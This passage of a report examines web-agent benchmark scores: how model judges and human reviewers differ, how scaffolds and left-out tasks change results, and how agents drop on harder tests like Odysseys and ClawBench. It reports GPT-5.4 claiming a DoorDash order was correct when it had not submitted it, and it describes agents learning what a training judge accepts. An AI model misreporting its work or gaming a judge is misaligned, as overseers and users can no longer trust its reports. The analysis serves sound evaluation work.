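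The other three rows are better evidence. WebJudge scored Gemini 2.5 a point below Operator, while human reviewers scored it almost 8 points above. WebJudge also wrongly rejected at least 14% of Navigator's attempts, or more than one in six of the successful ones. It had scored Operator 3 points too low, but adding 3 points to Navigator's score would still leave it 11 points too low. In Li's coding data, correcting a new version's score with the previous version's error rates raised the average error of comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

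### The judge's question and the evidence

A judge must also decide how to rate an attempt when the record doesn't show whether it succeeded. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, tested how much this decision matters. They took attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL at the same 300 tasks from other web benchmarks. Three models judged these attempts under two instructions, one to decide whether the agent had probably succeeded and the other to decide whether the record supported success.

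With the model Astra as judge and only the final screenshot as visual evidence, the stricter question lowered Claude's success rate from 26.7% to 14.5% and Qwen's from 18.3% to 13.2%. Claude's lead on the same attempts shrank from 8.33 points to 1.33, the largest effect the team found. When allowed to answer "unresolved", Astra did so for 23% of Claude's attempts and 13% of Qwen's, which explains why the stricter question lowered Claude's rate more. In the other four combinations of judge and screenshots, the lead shrank by 1.2 to 3.7 points, and two of those changes could be due to chance.

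WebJudge's instructions are closer to the stricter question, since they count a filter with no visible effect as a failure. Some of its false rejections may therefore be due to missing evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a task to select the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. Claude clicked the right product, and Qwen clicked one in the first row. The record didn't show the products' positions, so Astra accepted both attempts under the lenient question and neither under the strict one. Once the researchers added the page layout to the record, Astra accepted only Claude's attempt under both questions.

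Dong and colleagues' judge, NavEval, automatically collects evidence that screenshots can miss. When an agent sets a filter, the browser often sends the chosen values to the website in a request. NavEval records these requests and removes irrelevant ones. A language model then reads the rest together with the task, the actions, the addresses of the pages visited and the final screenshot. For example, a request can show that the agent chose the years 2004 to 2012 even if no screenshot does.

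On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval agreed with human verdicts on 97.0% of attempts by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use. WebJudge with o4-mini reached 87.0% on the same three agents. The comparison isn't entirely even, because NavEval used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. NavEval may also have judged new attempts, since the WebJudge figures are identical to those from 2025, when Xue and colleagues described collecting actions and screenshots but not network requests.

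The comparison is fairer on Dong and colleagues' own tasks, where both judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5. NavEval agreed with human reviewers on 91.2% of attempts and WebJudge on 81.0%. Without the step that removes irrelevant requests, NavEval still agreed with them on 87.8%, so the requests themselves probably account for much of its advantage.

NavEval's 97.0% in the Online-Mind2Web comparison doesn't show how well it would judge a strong agent, because all three agents compared had completed only about 30% of tasks in 2025. On the team's own tasks, NavEval gave every agent a higher score than the human reviewers did, by 1.3 to 4.9 points. It also needs access to the browser's network traffic, which Xue and colleagues didn't have for Operator.

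### Human labels for both agents

Wang et al. and Li recommend the same method for comparing two agents. The developer picks a random sample of tasks and has people judge both agents' attempts at them. Both agents are judged on the same tasks so that a sample with many easy ones helps both. The human verdicts give a direct estimate of the difference in success rates, and the model judge's verdicts on all the tasks can make that estimate more precise.

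Suppose people judge 50 of 300 tasks and find a lead of 12 points. By the model judge's verdicts, the lead is 9 points on those 50 tasks but only 5 on all 300, which suggests that the sample happened to favour the leading agent. Wang and colleagues' method lowers the human estimate by a fraction of that 4-point difference. The fraction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones in the sample. If it is one half, the corrected lead is 10 points. If the judge always overstates the lead by the same amount, the error cancels out in the subtraction.

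In repeated draws of 50 tasks, this correction reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37% compared with human labels alone. It identified the leading agent with 95% confidence in 48% to 62% of the draws, compared with 41% for human labels alone. Even so, 50 tasks often weren't enough to confirm a true lead of almost 11 points. Li found a smaller benefit on coding tasks, where adding the judge narrowed the margin of error by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks.

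The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that runs the official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, has outsourced human evaluation to Careerflow. According to the company's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, several trained reviewers judge each attempt, and a quality check then resolves disagreements. Careerflow charges developers $3,500 for all 300 attempts and $10 for each later one, and donates part of the fee to the Ohio State group. A leaderboard entry needs both this evaluation and a WebJudge score.

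The OSU NLP Group publishes human verdicts task by task, which lets others check them. This is useful because developers pay for the evaluation of their own agents. For automatic scores, the group asks developers to use o4-mini and to leave the agent's final answer out of the evidence. Scores published elsewhere don't have to follow these rules. Steel.dev notes, for example, that Browser Use used its own judge.

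Human evaluation also has a margin of uncertainty. For a later version of Navigator, Yutori (2026) first reported 94.5% from an internal evaluation, and the Ohio State group and Careerflow then arrived at 97.3%. The two results differ by about eight tasks, which is more than the gap between some of the current top agents.

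## Scores since the study, and whether they can be compared

When the 2025 study came out, Operator's 61.3% was the highest score on Online-Mind2Web. A year later, several developers had reported more than 90%. They used different judges and scaffolds, and some seem to have left tasks out.

Most of the high scores come from developers testing their own agents. In February 2026, Jain's *Online Mind2Web* reported 100% for an agent called Blink, without explaining who or what judged it. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for that model and 70.9% for the agent mode of the company's Atlas browser. Browser Use reached 97% the same month. Its co-founder Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, called this the highest score ever, although Blink's reported score was higher. In May, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* quoted a customer who had measured 84%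 for the new model.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, have scored lower. Ant Group's Venus Team reported 78.3% in its *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). Ai2, a research institute, reported 75.3% for its new web agent in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (December 2026). A smaller model in *BrowserForge* (2026) reached 38.0%.

Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) runs many models under one protocol, and its best result is 42.3%.

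| Who judged or ran the test | Agent | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Operator | April 2025 | 61.3% |
| Human reviewers | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 2025 | 69.0% |
| Human reviewers | Navigator | 2025 | 78.7% |
| Human reviewers | Navigator, later version | 2026 | 97.3% |
| Official leaderboard, type of judge unclear | ACT-1, two versions (listed by Steel.dev) | July and August 2025 | 45.7%, then 57.3% |
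| HAL | SeeAct with GPT-5 | Model from August 2025 | 42.3% |
| HAL | Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | Model from May 2025 | 40.0% |
| HAL | Browser Use with GPT-5 | Model from August 2025 | 32.0% |
| Developer | UI-TARS-2 (listed by Steel.dev) | September 2025 | 88.2% |
| Developer | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 92.8% |
| Developer | Browser Use Cloud | March 2026 | 97% |
| Developer, or a competitor's table | Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | By April 2026 | 90.5% or 86% |
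| Developer, or a competitor's table | TinyFish | By April 2026 | 90% or 81% |
| Anthropic customer | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 84% |
| Developer, using WebJudge-7B | BrowserForge-9B | August 2026 | 38.0% |
| Developer | UI-Venus-2 27B | By September 2026 | 78.3% |
| Developer | MolmoWeb 2 27B | December 2026 | 75.3% or 63.0% |

The later Navigator's score of 97.3% is the strongest evidence that an agent can complete nearly all of the tasks, because outside reviewers judged the attempts for the official leaderboard. This result makes the other scores above 90% more plausible but doesn't confirm any of them.

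### One model in several scaffolds

HAL has paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. The newest model on its list is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the list's 42.3% is not evidence against scores from 2026. The list is more useful for showing how much the scaffold affects a score.

HAL reports results for the SeeAct and Browser Use scaffolds on separate pages. GPT-5 completed 42.3% of tasks in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser Use, and OpenAI's o3 also scored 10 points higher in SeeAct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning set to high, did better in Browser Use, completing 39.3% of tasks compared with 30.3% in SeeAct. GPT-5 therefore leads Claude 3.7 by 12 points in SeeAct but trails it by 7 in Browser Use. HAL ran each combination only once, but three gaps of 9 to 10 points between scaffolds are unlikely to be chance.

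SeeAct, the better scaffold for GPT-5, was also cheaper. HAL lists its cost as $171, compared with $736 for Browser Use. HAL warned in October 2026 that some of its listed costs are double the real ones, but even if only the Browser Use figure were doubled, Browser Use would still cost more than twice as much as SeeAct.

Ai2 got 57.7% from GPT-5 with another scaffold, which labels the elements on each screenshot, according to The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*. GPT-5's three scores therefore range from 32.0% to 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's scores differ by about as much, from 65.8% in Ai2's December 2026 comparison to 90.5% with Agent Browser Protocol, a scaffold from an independent developer. The judges probably differed too, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap.

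The scores of BrowserForge and UI-Venus-2 are easier to compare because both have 9-billion-parameter versions that started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Before further training, that model scored 29.3% in BrowserForge's test and 27.3% in the Venus Team's, so the two tests were about equally hard for it. After training, BrowserForge's version reached 38.0% and the Venus Team's reached 74.0%. Some of that gap could still come from differences in how the judges score strong agents, but 36 points is a large gap to attribute to that alone.

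### Why some agents have two scores

Steel.dev lists Agent Browser Protocol at 90.53%, while Müller's table gives 86%. The first figure can't be a share of 300 tasks, because 271 successes would be 90.33% and 272 would be 90.67%. However, 258 successes would be 86% of 300 tasks and 90.53% of 285. Most likely, the developer left out 15 tasks and Browser Use counted them as failures.

The same explanation could also account for TinyFish's 90% and 81%, since 243 successes are 90% of 270 tasks and 81% of 300. The evidence is weaker here, because many other combinations of successes and tasks would give the same round percentages. Steel.dev and Müller both cite TinyFish's blog for their figures, and Steel.dev says all 300 runs are public.

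Neither GPT-5.4's 92.8% nor UI-TARS-2's 88.2% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 300. Each developer must have averaged several runs or verdicts, or left tasks out. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say which it did or name a judge. It does give some of the settings. The model worked from screenshots alone, with reasoning effort at "xhigh", in a research environment that may behave differently from ChatGPT.

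A user of the Korean PyTorch forum pointed out in *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) that the model's own paper gives two scores: a headline figure of 75.3%, and 63.0% (95% confidence interval 57.3% to 68.3%) in an appendix. The user suspects that the two evaluations had different settings. Only the higher score puts MolmoWeb 2 ahead of Opus 4.6, which scored 65.8%.

The headline score was 64.8% before reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempted tasks on live websites and learned from a model judge's verdicts. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged both these training attempts and the test. An agent trained this way can learn to do tasks better, but it can also learn what this particular judge accepts. MolmoWeb 2 also improved on Odysseys, a test of longer tasks, from 37.8% to 46.0%. The standard judge for Odysseys is a Gemini model, so if Ai2 used it, at least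 some of the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-6 Luna.

### Browser Use's 97%

Browser Use Cloud completed 291 of the 300 tasks, according to a judge that the company built from Anthropic's Claude. Unlike WebJudge, this judge mainly assesses the agent's final answer. Under its published instructions, it should check whether the user got what they needed, however the agent got there, and accept reasonable interpretations of the task. Specific details count only if the record shows that the agent reached their source.

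This judge would accept some attempts that WebJudge rejects by design, such as one that finds the right monitor with a keyword search. It could also accept a wrong answer, for example if the agent opens a real product page and says that product is the cheapest when it isn't.

Browser Use's judge also accepts "not found" as an answer if it rates the agent's search as thorough enough, whereas WebJudge requires the empty results page as evidence.

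Müller argues that the old kind of judge no longer works. The company's biggest improvement was letting the agent write Python code that extracts data from a page's HTML. A screenshot may show none of this, so a judge that relies on screenshots can mistake a correct answer for an invented one. This is a reasonable objection to WebJudge, but it also means the 97% measures something different from Operator's 61.3%. Operator had to find and use the filters on the page, which was where it failed most often.

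Browser Use aligned its judge with human verdicts, but Müller doesn't say how often they agreed. *StructAgent* (2026) reports agreement for its own judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. On 150 attempts that humans had also labeled, the judge agreed with the human label on 129, wrongly accepted 7 and wrongly rejected 14.

A mediocre agent could not easily score 97%, even with a fairly lenient judge. If the agent had completed 80% of the tasks, the judge would have had to count 51 of its 60 failures as successes to reach that score. WebJudge's most lenient version counted 37% of Operator's failures as successes. At that rate, and with no successes rejected, a score of 97% would correspond to a true rate of about 95%.

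The rate could be higher, though, because of how Browser Use developed the agent. The company gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, access to its evaluation system and had it improve the web agent in a loop of 20 cycles. The company ran several of these loops in parallel and kept the best versions. Müller writes that the aligned judge was key to this. If the loops used the same judge that later produced the 97% score, they could have favoured answers that this judge tends to accept, including wrong ones.

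Müller acknowledges that such a loop tends to overfit, and spent most of the merging time rejecting fixes for single tasks. The loop used only training data, and the agent also improved on older, unseen datasets. Müller calls the gain on Online-Mind2Web a side effect, but doesn't say whether any of its 300 tasks were in the training data.

Browser Use didn't remove any tasks, and it published its prompts, answers and verdicts. Other people can check whether an answer fits the task, but not fully how the agent got it, because the published result files have no field for actions or screenshots. Browser Use describes two of its nine failures, the frog meme and the chess puzzle, as impossible for any browser agent. That seems doubtful, since the benchmark sets its difficulty levels by the number of steps people needed.

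### Other changes that affect scores over time

A live test changes even when its name and number of tasks stay the same. The Ohio State team replaces broken tasks, so an agent tested in late 2026 may not face the same 300 tasks that Operator did. WebVoyager has changed more visibly. The Venus Team used a version that removed about 48 tasks that had become impossible and updated the dates in around 50 others. Expired tasks lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to the agent, so removing them raises the score.

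Websites also block automated browsers. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among the company's improvements, and the Venus Team trained its agent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. Both changes can raise a score without making the agent better at using filters or filling in forms.

Developers can also raise scores by allowing more steps or attempts per task. The 2025 study stopped three of its agents after 25 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps on Odysseys. The first MolmoWeb completed 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks on one try and 60.5% with the best of four, according to Ai2's *MolmoWeb-8B*. The strongest models can be expensive to run. Browser Use reports in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that it spent $581 to run Claude Fable 5 on 100 tasks from its own test.

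Because the tasks are public, they can end up in training data. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on them, but has no way to enforce this. Agents can also benefit from practising on the same websites. The Venus Team took some of its training websites from public web-agent benchmarks, though its report doesn't describe training on the tasks themselves. Unlike the original Mind2Web, Online-Mind2Web doesn't score familiar and unfamiliar websites separately.

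Finally, the top scores on Online-Mind2Web are so close to 100% that they leave little room for improvement. With 300 tasks, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about two points. The later Navigator's 97.3% and Browser Use's 97% differ by one task. On BU Bench, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 scored 80%, 12 points ahead of the next model.

### Lower scores on harder tests

In 2025, agents with high scores on WebVoyager did much worse on Online-Mind2Web. Agents with high scores on Online-Mind2Web now show a similar drop on newer tests.

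In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a test of 200 long tasks. They based 90 on the browsing histories of people in the US and UK, wrote 30 themselves and had a language model generate the other 80. One task is to find a recipe, a particular colour of Dutch oven and a video on installing a dishwasher part. A harder one involves planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. A judge checks the agent's work on each task against about six requirements, and the agent has to meet all of them for a perfect score.

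ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live websites. The tasks involve actions that change something, such as placing an order, applying for a job or sending a message. To avoid real purchases, the software blocks the final request before it reaches the website. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the results in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车* (2026).

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys, perfect score | ClawBench |
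|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 92.8% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 65.8% to 90.5% | 44.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 31.0% | About 33% |
| MolmoWeb 2 27B | 94.2% | 75.3% | 46.0% | – |
| UI-Venus-2 27B | 93.4% | 78.3% | 66.3% | – |

GPT-5.4's drop from 92.8% to 33.5% is larger than Operator's in 2025 and about the same as Browser Use's. The drop alone doesn't show that the earlier score was inflated, because the second test is harder. If an agent completes 93% of short tasks, and a long task consists of six such tasks with independent errors, it will complete only 65% of the long ones. GPT-5.4 did much worse than that, so length probably isn't the only reason for the drop. The settings also differed, since Jang and colleagues ran the models themselves on a virtual Linux desktop.

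Jang and colleagues also applied Online-Mind2Web's judge to Odysseys, where Opus 4.6 scored only 37.0% under it. On 120 attempts with human labels, that judge matched the labels 75% of the time, compared with 93% for the checklist. Using the older judge on both tests would therefore overstate how much worse agents do on Odysseys.

ClawBench tests abilities that Online-Mind2Web mostly leaves out. Many of Sonnet 4.6's failures involved logins and bot protection, and the Ohio State team had excluded strongly protected sites from Online-Mind2Web. Six of the eight models also often reached the final confirmation page but didn't submit. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 put the right product in the basket on a cosmetics site, then stopped halfway through typing the street address.

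GPT-5.4 seems to have scored 6.5% mostly because it stopped too early. It made 13 tool calls per task on average, compared with 61 for Sonnet 4.6, and ended 85 of the 153 tasks itself. The two models scored almost the same on Odysseys, so the large gap on ClawBench probably reflects how GPT-5.4 behaved in that setup. Some of that behavior could be deliberate caution about purchases, since OpenAI lets developers choose when the model should ask for confirmation. But GPT-5.4 also reported success when it had failed. When asked to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets on DoorDash, it reported that both items were correct without submitting the order.

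Dong and colleagues found that agents fail some tasks because they don't know the website. On the researchers' test, agents completed an average of 21.1% of tasks without instructions for using the site and 29.2% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result with instructions, at 45.2%.

Judging the same agent again on the same or similar tasks would give stronger evidence of inflation. When Akkil and colleagues did this, Operator's WebVoyager score fell from 87% to 68.6%. Only one score above 90% in the table has had a comparable check, in which outside reviewers raised Navigator's score from 94.5% to 97.3%. OpenAI and Browser Use haven't reported a human evaluation of their scores.

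The newer tests do replicate another finding from 2025, that an easy test can hide large differences between agents. MolmoWeb 2 and UI-Venus-2 are less than a point apart on WebVoyager and 3 points apart on Online-Mind2Web, but 20 points apart on Odysseys. Each team tested its own agent, so part of that gap may come from differences in settings. Odysseys is also getting easier for agents. The best score in the original paper, published in April 2026, was 44.5%, and UI-Venus-2 had reached 66.3% by September.
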